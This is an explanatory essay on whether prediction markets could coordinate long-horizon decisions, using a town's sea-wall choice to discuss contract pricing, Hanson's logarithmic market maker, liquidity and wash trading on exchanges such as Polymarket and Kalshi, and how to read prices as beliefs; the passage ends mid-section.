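# Prediction markets and the coordination of decisions across time

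## What a traded bet is and what its price could coordinate

In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts on future events. The simplest kind of contract (or claim) pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Its price falls between zero and a dollar, and people can read it as a rough estimate of how likely the event is. Much of the trading is on ball games and elections, which are over within days or months. Some supporters think such prices could also guide decisions whose results arrive decades later, and perhaps even help settle matters between people who live at different times.

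Suppose a coastal town must decide now whether to build a sea wall against the floods of the 2050s. The wall is expensive, and most of the councillors will have died or retired before anyone learns whether it was worth the money. Knowledge of the danger is spread among several people. The harbour master has watched the tides for forty years, an insurer has records of many past claims, and a geologist suspects that the ground under the quay is sinking. Suppose also that an exchange lists a contract that pays $1 if seawater covers the harbour road at any time from 2050 to 2059, and that the contract trades at 30 cents.

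### How the contract works

The exchange pairs this YES contract with a NO contract, which pays $1 if the road stays dry. Exactly one of the two will pay, so anyone who holds both is sure of $1. The pair is a complete set, meaning one contract on each possible outcome of a question. A complete set for a race with five candidates has five contracts.

An exchange creates new contracts in complete sets of one YES and one NO. If one trader offers 30 cents for YES and another offers 70 cents for NO, the exchange gives each a contract and holds the dollar as collateral until settlement, when the outcome is officially determined and the winner is paid. Because the dollar is already set aside, the winner gets paid even if the loser has gone bankrupt, so strangers can bet against each other over thirty years without trusting each other, though they do have to trust the exchange. *Polymarket-v1 Database*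 (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes the same arrangement on Polymarket, a large exchange that settles its trades on a blockchain. A YES at $0.60 is equivalent there to a NO at $0.40, and users can "mint" a pair or "merge" it back into money.

Minting and merging keep the sum of the two prices close to $1. If YES stood at 30 cents and NO at 75, anyone could mint a pair for $1, sell the halves for $1.05 and keep five cents whatever the outcome. If the two prices came to 95 cents, the same person could buy both and merge them for $1. Either trade pushes the sum back towards $1, though small gaps can remain. In September 2016, the University of Iowa's *Iowa Electronic Markets lets traders sell futures on election candidates* (2016) gave prices totalling $1.02 in a market on shares of the two-party vote, with Hillary Clinton at 57 cents and Donald Trump at 45. The two prices may have been recorded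 at different times, or traders may not have thought a two-cent gap worth the effort when each could invest at most $500.

A trader who thinks a price is wrong expects to profit from it. Call the price of YES *p* and the trader's own probability *q*. Buying one contract gains 1 − *p* with probability *q* and loses *p* with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected profit is

*q*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *q*)*p* = *q* − *p*.

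If the geologist puts the chance of a flooded road at 45%, each 30-cent YES contract has an expected profit of 15 cents and a 55% chance of losing the whole 30. A sceptic who puts the chance at 20% would buy NO at 70 cents instead and expect to make 10. Buying YES pushes its price up and buying NO pushes it down, until nobody with money to spare thinks another trade is worthwhile. The geologist can also sell before 2060. If the quay keeps sinking and other people come to agree with the geologist, the contract might sell for 40 cents in 2030.

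This arithmetic leaves out the wait for payment. A guaranteed dollar in 2060 is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar could earn interest until then. The discount factor for a date is today's value of a guaranteed dollar paid on that date. At 3% interest a year, the discount factor for a payment 34 years away is 1/1.03³⁴, or about 37 cents.

### Futures prices and scattered knowledge

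The University of Iowa likens its market to the exchanges where investors trade gold, wheat or pork bellies. The trading is similar, but a wheat future is a different kind of promise from an event contract. Its buyer and seller agree today on a price, called the futures price, for wheat that the seller will deliver next September. The buyer is due the wheat however the harvest turns out, and gains or loses the difference between the futures price and what wheat costs in September. A futures price therefore combines every harvest the traders can imagine into one amount in dollars a bushel, whereas the price of an event contract concerns a single yes-or-no question.

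Some contracts fall in between, because they pay in proportion to a quantity. Iowa Electronic Markets' *1988 Presidential Election Market* describes an early example, with contracts on Michael Dukakis, George Bush, Jesse Jackson and the rest of the field. Each contract paid $2.50 multiplied by the candidate's share of the vote. Vote shares add up to 100%, so a set of all four was worth exactly $2.50, which is what the organisers charged for it. The town could use the same design for a contract that pays one cent for every centimetre the sea rises by 2055.

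For the town, though, the larger difference is outside the exchange. Wheat futures are tied to actual wheat, so a farmer who sees a high price for next September has a reason to plant more. The flood contract only moves money between traders. It leads to a wall only if somebody reads the price and decides to build one.

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) makes the classic argument for letting prices handle scattered knowledge. Hayek argued that the facts a planner would need are never all in one place. They are spread among many people, often in incomplete and contradictory form, and a good part of them is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as where a machine is idle, a ship is half empty or a warehouse has a surplus. Statistics can't convey this knowledge to a central office, because compiling them removes the differences between places. Prices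 let people adjust to such facts without knowing them. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise on it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. The few people who see the cause act on it, their trades move the price, and the adjustment spreads to the substitutes for tin and then to the substitutes for those.

An event contract gathers scattered knowledge into a price. The harbour master, the insurer and the geologist each trade on what they know, and each trade moves the price a little towards that knowledge. They never have to meet, publish anything or persuade a committee. But the contract's price doesn't give people the same incentive to act as the price of a good they need to buy. When tin becomes more expensive, a manufacturer uses less of it to save money, whereas a council that sees the flood contract rise from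 30 to 50 cents can ignore it.

Hayek's essay also gives the sea wall less support than it may seem to. He was mainly concerned with how traders and managers adjust quickly to local changes from day to day. He allowed that a well-chosen body of experts may be in the best position where scientific knowledge is concerned, though he added that the difficulty is then choosing the experts. Whether the road floods in the 2050s depends partly on local facts, such as the sinking quay, and partly on how fast the oceans rise, which is a scientific question. A market might still do better than a panel on such a question, for instance by weighing rival experts' views against one another, but that would need its own evidence, which Hayek's tin example doesn't provide. And while a tin user can respond to the price without knowing why tin is scarce, the town's engineers need to know the cause of the flooding,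 because a wall that stops storm waves may not stop water seeping up through sinking ground. A price of 30 cents doesn't show which of these to expect.

### From Iowa to Kalshi

People have bet on who would be the next pope since at least 1503. Modern prediction markets, which are set up to produce information, began at the University of Iowa in 1988, after polls failed to predict Jesse Jackson's win in the Michigan Democratic primary. Three economists there, Robert Forsythe, Forrest Nelson and George Neumann, wondered whether a market would have done better and opened one for that year's presidential election. About a hundred investors on campus took part, and their prices came closer to the final vote shares than most polls did. The university kept the project small and non-profit. By mid-September 2016, its five markets for that year's elections had drawn more than 2,100 traders, who had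 invested about $267,000 in total.

The next step was to use such markets to inform policy. In 2001 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, began funding work on prediction markets, including a project that became the Policy Analysis Market. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who worked on it, describes its history in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. Traders were to forecast, quarter by quarter, the military activity, political instability and economic growth of eight countries, along with US military activity and financial involvement in each. The team had wanted to cover the whole world but narrowed the plan to the Middle East because the Economist Intelligence Unit, which was to judge the instability afterwards, charged so much for each country. The designers cared most about letting traders bet on combinations, such as how moving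 American troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there, then stability in the neighbouring countries, and then the price of oil.

The project never opened. On 28 July 2003 two senators attacked it in public, and the government cancelled it the next morning. One of them, Ron Wyden, called it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". *A CASE FOR TERROR FUTURES?* (2003) reports his words alongside Hanson's defence that a market gathers intelligence without paying off unsavoury characters. Hanson maintains that the senators were wrong to say people would bet on individual attacks, and each bet was to be limited to a few tens of dollars. But the senators' alarm had some basis, since the planned forecasts included Western casualties from terrorism, and a sample screen on the project's website showed the assassination of Yasser Arafat as a possible topic.

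DARPA's *FUTUREMAP PROGRAM CANCELED* (2003) gave two open questions as the official reasons for stopping the program. The first was whether adversaries could manipulate the market. The second was whether people would keep trading once the authorities used the prices to prevent the attacks they were betting on. Some version of the second question applies to any market whose prices someone means to act on, including the town's.

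Commercial exchanges have since grown much larger than the Iowa market, which was partly a classroom exercise. Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings*, puts trading on Kalshi, a US exchange, at about $142 billion for the third quarter of 2026. About $68 billion of that involved parlays, bundles of bets that pay only if every bet wins. Volume is a generous measure of size because it counts a contract every time it changes hands, and it can also include duplicate records. When Qin and Yang removed the records created by Polymarket's own routing addresses, the exchange's measured volume from November 2022 to April 2026 fell from $61 billion to $28.6 billion.

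The election figures are more useful for distant questions. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, counted $2.7 billion of trading on the midterms and already more than $3 billion on the 2028 presidential race. People will therefore trade heavily on an event two years away, at least when it is a presidential election. The town's question is about something thirty years away that hardly anyone outside the town cares about.

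The legal status of prediction markets is unsettled. Federal appeals courts have split two to one over whether Kalshi's sports contracts are exempt from state gambling laws, and petitions are pending at the Supreme Court (Vladeck, 2026, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator, approved a new rule for some event contracts on 4 December, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026).

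### Three meanings of coordination

The proposal that prediction markets could coordinate decisions across time can mean any of three things, some considerably more ambitious than others.

The most modest kind of success is **estimating** a distant outcome now. When the flood contract trades at 30 cents, the council, the insurer and the couple thinking of buying a house on the quay all see the same figure. Their plans then fit together somewhat better than if each had relied on a private guess. Iowa's record against the polls is evidence for this over horizons of months.

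A stronger proposal is **choosing** an option now by its estimated effect on the distant outcome. The town would need to estimate the chance of a flood both with the wall and without it. The Policy Analysis Market's question about troops in Saudi Arabia was meant to produce estimates of this kind. Futarchy, Hanson's proposed system of government, would go further and use such prices to select policies.

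In the most ambitious reading, coordination across time means moving resources or settling disagreements between people living at different dates. Today's taxpayers would pay for a wall that keeps the residents of the 2050s dry. The town might borrow so that those residents pay a share, or it might buy claims that pay out on a given date if the sea has risen. Either way, somebody has to decide what each group owes the other.

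The price of a flood contract can be an accurate forecast without showing whether a wall would help. Suppose that traders think the town is as likely as not to build the wall, that the chance of a flood is 5% with the wall and 55% without it, and that the contract reflects all of this correctly. Leaving the discount factor aside, its price is half of 5 cents plus half of 55 cents, or 30 cents. If the wall would be useless and the chance of a flood is 30% either way, the price is also 30 cents. Both prices are correct forecasts, but the wall reduces the chance of a flood only in the first case. This is a milder form of DARPA's worry about acting on the prices, since the price of the flood contract already includes the traders' guess about what the council will do.

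A good pair of estimates, one with the wall and one without, also wouldn't settle who should pay. Two councillors can agree on what the wall costs and that it cuts the chance of a flood from 55% to 5%, yet vote differently because one thinks the town owes its grandchildren a dry harbour and the other thinks the grandchildren will be richer and can build their own wall. Neither thinks the estimates are wrong, so neither has a reason to trade. The people with the most at stake can't trade either, because most of those who will live with or without the wall in 2055 are children now or not yet born. Hayek's users of tin, by contrast, were all in the market at the same time and could bid against each other for the metal.

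## Setting up trading and paying for liquidity

Listing the flood contract doesn't mean anyone will trade it. Suppose the geologist offers to buy YES at 40 cents. The harbour master, who puts the chance of a flood at 30%, would seem to profit by selling. But the geologist has presumably seen something under the quay, so her offer is a reason to think 30% is too low. She ought to wonder in turn whether he is willing to sell because of something he has learned in forty years of watching the tides. If both think this through, they may not trade, and the town gets no price.

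### Why well-informed people may refuse to bet

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that under certain conditions new private information leads to no trade, whatever the rules of the exchange. Traders must dislike risk, at least slightly, and must already have made every trade that suits them for other reasons, such as insurance. They may start from different opinions, but they must agree on how to read new evidence. Finally, it must be common knowledge that everyone finds the deal acceptable, meaning that each trader knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

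In their worked example, two people may bet a dollar on a yes-or-no question. The clue to the answer is a number from 1 to 5, in this case 3, and each person learns only part of it. The first learns that it is 3 or 4, which makes yes two-thirds likely, and the second learns that it is 2 or 3, which makes no two-thirds likely. If each goes by their own information alone, both accept the bet.

Now suppose each person considers what the other would do. If the clue were 1, the second person would know it and refuse to bet on no, because yes would be likely. So if the first person knew only that the clue was 1 or 2, they could infer from the second person's acceptance that it was 2. A clue of 2 favours no, so the first person would refuse too. The second person, who knows the clue is 2 or 3, can therefore infer from the first person's acceptance that it is 3. By the same reasoning from the other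 end of the scale, the first person also concludes that the clue is 3. At 3, yes and no are equally likely, so neither person expects to gain, and any dislike of risk stops the bet.

In this model, prices can still move to reflect what everybody knows without any trades. This also means that nobody can profit from knowing more than the others, so nobody would pay for a survey of the quay in order to trade on the results.

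People do trade in real markets, so the conditions must fail somewhere. An informed trader can win money from a hedger, who accepts a slightly bad price in return for protection. The owner of a quayside hotel might pay 32 cents for YES contracts worth 30, because they pay out if the hotel floods. Informed traders can also win money from people who are mistaken, enjoy betting or want to show off what they know. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, doubted that a new market could attract much more of this trading without taking it from other markets. Plenty of enthusiasts are willing to lose money on a presidential race, but probably not on the state of a harbour road in the 2050s, so that market would have to rely on the hotel and a few other hedgers, or on a sponsor who is prepared to lose money on purpose.

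### Order books, pools and market makers

Most large exchanges use an order book, which is a list of standing offers. One person offers to buy 200 YES contracts at 27 cents, another offers to sell 100 at 33, and a trade takes place when someone accepts either offer. The spread is the gap between the highest buying price and the lowest selling price, here six cents. A trader who buys at 33 and immediately sells gets back only 27. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes the spread as compensation for the risk that people take by posting offers, which they can revise or cancel as news arrives.

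With an order book, the exchange risks none of its own money and no sponsor has to lose any, which suits a busy market. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that prediction markets moved from automated market makers to order books once trading volume grew, and gives Polymarket's redesign as the example. A busy exchange may still choose to encourage liquidity. Kalshi has a liquidity incentive programme and a separate programme for market makers, both listed in the references of *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (2026).

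Standing offers are the weak point of a market with few traders. An insurer who offers to sell YES at 33 cents and then goes on holiday may return to find that someone bought everything on offer on the morning of a bad ground survey. Hanson points out that this risk leads people to post fewer long-standing offers. He also describes a case in which no trade happens in an ordinary market, because only one person is informed and everyone else, knowing they are uninformed, refuses to take the other side of the bet.

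Racecourses commonly use a parimutuel pool instead. All the stakes go into one pot, and those who backed the winner share it in proportion to what they put in. If people have staked $300 on a flood and $700 on a dry road, the pool implies a 30% chance of a flood, and each dollar on the flood would return $3.33. Nobody has to find a partner at an agreed price, and the organiser can't lose money. But the odds keep changing until the pool closes, so a well-informed bettor does best to bet at the last moment, but the town needs the estimate now. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) describes a dynamic version in which the price of a share moves with demand and holders can sell early. However, the payoff of each share remains unknown until the end, and apart from a small stake from the organiser, the winnings still come from other bettors.

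An automated market maker is a program that always quotes a price for any contract, so trading needs only one trader. The program can lose money, and a sponsor covers the loss. Chen and Pennock explain that this also gets around the no-trade theorem, because the traders gain what the sponsor loses. They therefore have a reason to take part even if they are all perfectly rational. An automated market maker looks like the natural choice for the harbour road.

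A market may not be the best choice, though. *Prediction Markets*, an account of laboratory experiments with few traders, compared continuous trading through an order book with three alternatives. When the information was complex, the order book did worse than an iterated poll, in which people give estimates, see what the others said, and revise. The harbour master, the insurer and the geologist could complete such a poll in an afternoon, if the town knew to invite them.

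### Hanson's logarithmic rule

By 2010, according to Chen and Pennock, the usual automated market maker for prediction markets was Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. It grew out of an older way of paying a single expert for a forecast. The expert reports a probability for each outcome and receives *a* + *b* ln *r*, where *r* is the probability reported for whatever then happens, and *a* and *b* are sums that the sponsor chooses. If the geologist believes that the chance of a flood is *q* and reports *r*, her expected payment, leaving out *a*, is

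*b*[*q* ln *r* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *r*)].

The slope of this expression is *b*[*q*/*r* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*)], which is zero when *r* = *q*, so she does best by reporting what she believes.

Paying several experts this way leaves the sponsor with several different answers and several bills. Hanson's solution was to make them take turns with one shared report. Anyone may replace the current probabilities, on condition that they pay what the previous person was due. If an outcome happens, a person who moved its probability from *p* to *p*′ ends up with

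*b* ln *p*′ − *b* ln *p*,

which is a loss for anyone who moved it the wrong way. Adding these amounts over everybody who took a turn, all the probabilities in between cancel. The sponsor owes only *b* ln(final probability) − *b* ln(opening probability). The final probability can't be more than 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. So if *n* outcomes each open at 1/*n*, the sponsor loses at most −*b* ln(1/*n*) = ***b* ln *n***, however many people trade.

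The same rule works with contracts in place of reports. Let *s*₁ to *s*ₙ be the numbers of contracts the program has sold on each outcome, and let *C* be a running total that rises by whatever traders pay. If outcome *i* happens, a trader's net gain is the rise in *s*ᵢ minus the rise in *C*. For this to equal the rise in *b* ln *p*ᵢ, the price must be *p*ᵢ = exp((*s*ᵢ − *C*)/*b*), where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. The prices also have to add up to 1, and only one value of *C* achieves that:

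*C* = *b* ln[exp(*s*₁/*b*) + … + exp(*s*ₙ/*b*)].

Substituting this back in gives the price:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ/*b*) / [exp(*s*₁/*b*) + … + exp(*s*ₙ/*b*)].

A trader pays the value of *C* after the purchase minus its value before. Each contract sold on an outcome slightly raises the price of the next one, and a larger *b* makes the increase smaller.

### How much research a subsidy pays for

If the town sets *b* at $1,000 and opens the two-outcome flood contract at 50%, it can lose at most 1,000 × ln 2, or $693. Suppose the geologist thinks the chance of a flood is 60%. To move the price there, she buys 1,000 × ln(0.6/0.4), or about 405 YES contracts, for 1,000 × ln(0.5/0.4), or $223. If the road floods, she collects $405, for a profit of $182, and if it stays dry, she loses the $223. If 60% is right, her expected gain is 0.6 × $182 − 0.4 × $223, or about $20.

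She would gain the same $20 if her research had pointed to 40%, by buying NO. So before she begins, a study that she expects to shift the price by ten points in one direction or the other is worth $20 to her. At $50 an hour, that pays for 24 minutes. A bigger correction pays a good deal better, as the same formulas show:

| New price, from 50% | Contracts bought | Cost | Expected gain if the new price is right |
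|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 201 | $105 | $5 |
| 60% | 405 | $223 | $20 |
| 75% | 1,099 | $693 | $131 |
| 90% | 2,197 | $1,609 | $368 |

A trader's expected profit from a correction and the town's maximum loss both scale with *b*. For a ten-point correction to cover a $5,000 ground survey, *b* would have to be about $248,000, and the town would have to set aside $172,000 against its maximum loss. The town would expect to lose only $5,000 of that to the geologist. But if it already knows it wants a ground survey, hiring the geologist directly is much simpler. The subsidy makes more sense for knowledge that somebody already has and that the town wouldn't know to ask for. Twenty dollars might be enough to get the harbour master to enter an estimate, if he doesn't mind that the money could be tied up for thirty years.

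The opening price also affects the bill. Hanson (2007) shows in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that a sponsor minimises the expected cost by opening at its best estimate. If the town thinks the road has a 30% chance of flooding and opens at that price, it could lose up to $1,204 if the road floods, but no more than $357 if it stays dry. Weighted by the town's own probabilities, the maximum loss averages $611, compared with $693 if the market opened at 50%.

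Chen and Pennock call choosing *b* "more art than science". With *b* at $50, anyone with $11 could push the price from 50% to 60%. With *b* at $100,000, the same move takes more than $22,000, and most people in the town could hardly shift the price. One modified version lets *b* grow as people trade, but its prices can add up to more than a dollar.

Traders' budgets also limit how well the price reflects their beliefs. In *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules*, Fortnow and Sami (2018) studied traders who can't afford to move the price all the way to their beliefs. A harbour master who is sure the probability is 60% but has only $50 to risk can move the town's price to just over 52%, so his trade looks the same as one by a richer trader with a milder opinion. With two outcomes, his trade at least moves the price straight towards his belief. Fortnow and Sami proved that no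 scoring rule of the usual smooth kind can guarantee this for three or more outcomes, such as low, medium and high sea-level rise. Their alternative mechanism can, if traders declare and deposit their budgets first.

### Signs of a thin market

The first sign of thin trading on an order book is a wide spread. On 30 January 2012, the spread for Barack Obama's re-election on the exchange Intrade was 53.3% to 53.9%, which is narrow enough to be a usable forecast. Fortnow and Sami found a spread of 15.1% to 99.0% for whether Sarah Palin would endorse Mitt Romney.

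Spreads like Palin's are still common. Dubach (2026), in *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market*, gathered quotes from about 1.5 million Polymarket markets over 171 days, from February to August 2026. Across daily observations of each contract, the median spread was 3.8 cents, but the average was 19.4. A quarter of the observations had spreads of 26 cents or more, and one in twenty had spreads of 85 or more. For a flood contract centred on 30 cents, a 26-cent spread would mean offers to buy at 17 and to sell at 43, and almost everyone in town would put the chance of a flood between those prices. These figures exclude about a fifth of the observations, which had no meaningful spread.

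Contracts on unlikely events cost proportionally more to trade. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, examined 600 Polymarket markets: the 100 largest by volume, and 500 drawn at random from those with at least 100 trades in four weeks. Typical spreads were about 4% of the price for contracts between 40 and 60 cents, and about 18% for those under 10 cents. On a 5-cent contract, 18% is less than a cent, but it is much of what a trader could gain by correcting the price to 6 cents. The best available price typically accounted for only about 14% of the total offered at the ten best prices, so traders placing large orders soon have to accept worse prices.

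The number of people posting offers also matters. In the median market of that sample, the offers that traders accepted were about as spread out as if 32 equally active accounts had posted them. In the most concentrated market, the equivalent number was about three. Qin and Yang found that, across Polymarket's whole first-generation exchange, the top 1% of accounts posting offers supplied 84% of the volume on that side. The two findings are compatible if the same large accounts trade in many markets. Both describe markets that attracted some trade, and more than four-fifths of Dubach's sample was about cryptocurrency or sport. In a market on the harbour road, one insurer might well be the only participant posting offers.

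Other symptoms are easier to miss. The last trade at 30 cents may date from before the ground survey. An automated market maker shows no spread on very small trades, so a price at which nobody has traded looks the same as one that twenty traders have moved. If the town opens the contract at 50% and no one trades, the program will keep quoting 50%, which is only the town's own guess. Anyone reading the price needs to know when it last moved, how many people have moved it, and how large *b* is.

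However, a market with a wide spread can still produce a good forecast. Qin and Yang found smaller forecasting errors in Polymarket markets with wide spreads. They suggest that niche questions attract specialists instead of casual bettors, though specialists still need someone to win money from. Some of those questions may also have been easier.

### Where the volume is, and how much of it is real

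Trading is very uneven. Dubach found that in one week of March 2026, a single market accounted for two-thirds of the volume in the 100 largest. Markets are also spread unevenly across subjects. Of about a million ordinary yes-or-no markets that Qin and Yang sorted by category, nearly half were about sport, and fewer than 4,000 were about science and technology. An exchange's total volume is therefore a poor guide to whether its market on sea level would be liquid.

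Some of the volume is also fake. In wash trading, people trade with themselves or with partners to raise the volume without taking on a real position. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, looked for wash trading in Polymarket's records from November 2022 to October 2025. They scored each account by how regularly it closed the positions it opened. Ordinary market makers do this too, so they then repeatedly adjusted each account's score based on the scores of the accounts it traded with, because wash traders deal mostly with one another. They counted trades between two high-scoring accounts as likely wash trades.

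By this method, nearly 25% of the exchange's volume up to then looked like wash trading. The share peaked near 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% in early October. The share was 45% in sports markets, 17% in election markets and 3% in crypto markets. The exchange charged no fees at the time and let people open accounts anonymously. Many users also hoped it would reward heavy traders with a new cryptocurrency. Sirolly and colleagues stress that these figures are estimates, since no record proves which trades were fake.

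Dubach found a much lower figure for March 2026, a median of 1% per market and a maximum of 22%. But he counted only accounts trading with themselves and pairs that reversed a trade within minutes, so his figure is a lower bound. He also studied a different period, by which time Polymarket had begun to introduce fees, which make trading with oneself expensive. Either way, the town shouldn't take a large volume as evidence that many people have thought about the question.

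### Paying for combinations

The town will soon want more than one estimate. It may ask whether the road will flood, whether the council will build the wall, whether the quay will sink by more than 20 centimetres, and how these outcomes are related. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, ten have 1,024, and thirty have more than a billion. On an order book, every combination would need its own buyers and sellers, and nearly all would have none.

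A single logarithmic market maker can cover all the combinations. With ten questions and even odds at the start, its maximum loss is *b* ln 1,024, or $6,931 when *b* is $1,000, the same as for ten separate two-outcome markets. Hanson proved that, for the same *b*, the sponsor's maximum expected cost is never higher for the combined market than for the separate ones. He also showed that a bet on a flood *given that the council builds the wall* doesn't change the market's price for the wall being built, so the geologist can correct the part she understands without changing the rest.

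The money is divided among many possible bets, though, so the reward for each can be small. Suppose traders give the wall a 10% chance, and the geologist moves the probability of a flood given the wall from 50% to 60%. Her bet counts only if the council builds, so her expected gain is a tenth of $20, or $2. The difficulty of computing prices also limits how many questions and answers the market can handle. Hanson estimated that exact calculation is practical for about a dozen questions with a handful of answers each. Beyond that, the designer has to restrict what people can bet on.

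*Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2013) describes DAGGRE, a project that ran a combinatorial market on foreign events. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded it from September 2011 to May 2013. The market had about 100 questions open at a time and about 300 users a month. The project paid its users $3,000 a month for taking part and nothing extra for accuracy.

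## Reading a price as a belief

Suppose the flood contract is trading at 30 cents. The council would like to conclude that the people who know the road and the sea collectively put the chance of a flood at 30%. This assumes that trading has combined what the harbour master, the insurer and the geologist each knew, and that the price is some kind of average of their beliefs. Either assumption can be false, and even when both are true, the price can still be a bad forecast.

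### When trade pools what people know

On a real exchange, researchers can't check whether the price contains everything the traders know, because they can't see what each trader knows. In a laboratory they hand out the information themselves. Plott and Sunder (1988) did this in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*. According to their 1983 working paper of the same title, there were eleven markets, most with twelve traders. The traders were students in Chicago, California and Ahmedabad, and they bought and sold certificates whose value depended on whether a hidden state was X, Y or Z. If it was X, half the traders learned that it wasn't Y and the other half learned that it wasn't Z. No trader knew the state, but two with different clues could have worked it out by talking. The rules allowed them only to bid, offer and trade.

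Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, explain how bids alone could reveal a certificate's value. Suppose a certificate pays 50, 240 or 490 francs (the laboratory's currency) with equal probability, and the true value is 50. Traders whose clue rules out 240 expect 270 on average, and traders whose clue rules out 490 expect 145. If everyone relies only on their own clue, the price settles near 270, more than five times what the certificate will pay. But a trader whose clue ruled out 50 would bid up to 365. When no such bid appears, an attentive trader can conclude that nobody has that clue, so the value must be 50. The price should then fall to 50, even though no trader knew the value at the start.

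Plott and Sunder found that pooling failed when the only certificate paid different amounts to different traders. They suspected that traders need to know why others are bidding, and in these markets a high bid might come from someone with good news or from someone whose certificates paid more. Pooling succeeded when the certificate paid everyone the same, and when traders could buy a separate certificate for each state (a complete set). In one complete-set market, the certificate for X was worth 230 francs to the traders it paid most, and it sold for an average of 215 in the last round in which X was the true state.

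These results rested on only five markets. Corgnet and colleagues repeated all five, four times each, with 144 students, and the success largely disappeared. In the same round of the same market, the certificate for X sold for 98 francs on average. That is less than half the price implied by pooled information, and less than the 146 francs implied by the traders' separate clues. Across all sessions, assuming traders had pooled their clues didn't predict prices any better than assuming they hadn't.

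Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2022), in *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, then tested a market with both helpful features, a complete set and the same payment for everyone, and found robust pooling of information. They point out that many prediction markets have both features. The flood contract, which pays any holder the same dollar, has them too.

The resemblance isn't perfect, though. The students' clues added up to certainty, but the flood would still be uncertain even if the town's experts combined everything they know. In a 2018 experiment by Page and Siemroth, which Corgnet and colleagues mention, the combined clues left the answer uncertain, and a complete set didn't pool them. The town's market also shares the failed markets' problem, because other traders can't tell whether the owner of the hotel on the quay is bidding on news or only to insure the hotel.

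### Whose belief it is

*Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2004) showed that when traders disagree and stick to their opinions, the price can be far from their average belief.

In Manski's model, traders care only about their expected winnings, can't affect the price, and have budgets that are unrelated to their beliefs. In the simplest case, everyone has the same budget, say $100. If YES costs 60 cents and NO costs 40 cents, a trader who puts the chance at 61% spends the whole $100 on YES, as does one who puts it at 99%. Anyone below 60% spends everything on NO. At these prices, $100 buys about 167 YES contracts or 250 NO contracts. Every YES needs a matching NO, so there must be three buyers of YES for every two buyers of NO. A price of 60 cents therefore means that 60% of the traders put the chance above 60%, but it doesn't show how far above.

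At a price of 60 cents, the average belief could be as low as 36%, if the YES buyers all put the chance just above 60% and the NO buyers all put it close to zero (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36). It could be as high as 84%, if the YES buyers are nearly certain and the NO buyers all put the chance just below 60% (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84). For any price *p*, the limits are *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². At 30 cents, they are 9% and 51%, and the town would spend its money very differently at 9% than at 51%.

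Manski's traders behave oddly, however. They bet everything they have on the smallest difference of opinion. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied with a model in which traders are more careful. Their traders have log utility, which means that doubling their wealth is as good for them as halving it is bad. A trader with wealth *y* and belief *q* then buys

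*y*(*q* − *p*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

YES contracts, where a negative number means buying NO. The amount grows steadily with the size of the disagreement, so a trader at 61% buys very little. Purchases of YES and NO have to balance, so these amounts must add up to zero over all the traders. The denominator is the same for everyone and drops out, which leaves

*p* = (sum of *y* × *q*) / (sum of *y*).

The price is the average belief weighted by wealth. If rich and poor traders hold similar opinions, it is simply the average belief.

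Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tried other attitudes to risk. When beliefs were spread evenly over ten percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the average belief, except in Manski's case, which always gave the largest gap. The gaps grew as beliefs became more spread out, but were generally still very small for prices between 20 and 80 cents. On the eve of the 2004 US election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and about 62% of the public thought he was more likely to win. Assuming that traders thought like the public, Wolfers and Zitzewitz worked out several sets of beliefs that would fit both numbers. The average belief was close to 55% in each.

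Manski is right that a price alone doesn't reveal the average belief, but the two are probably close when traders are reasonably cautious and don't disagree wildly. Traders in the flood contract could disagree wildly if some think the sea will hardly rise and others think the road is doomed. The reply also assumes that traders have nothing at stake outside the market, but the hotel and the insurer do. If both buy YES as protection, the price can rise above what anybody believes.

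*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, makes the simpler objection to Manski that supporters of these markets want a good forecast and never needed the price to equal the average belief. That is fair, so the case for using the price has to rest on its forecasting record. But the town may also want to know how much its experts disagree, and a price can't show that. Manski suggested asking informed people for their probabilities directly and, if necessary, paying them by a scoring rule like the one Hanson built his market maker from.

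### How money moves to better forecasters

Weighting opinions by wealth is a more sensible way to find the truth if traders got their money by forecasting well, since people can also be rich for unrelated reasons. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, worked out how good forecasters gain wealth when everyone follows the Kelly rule. A Kelly bettor stakes the fraction of their wealth that makes it grow fastest over many bets, which is equivalent to having log utility.

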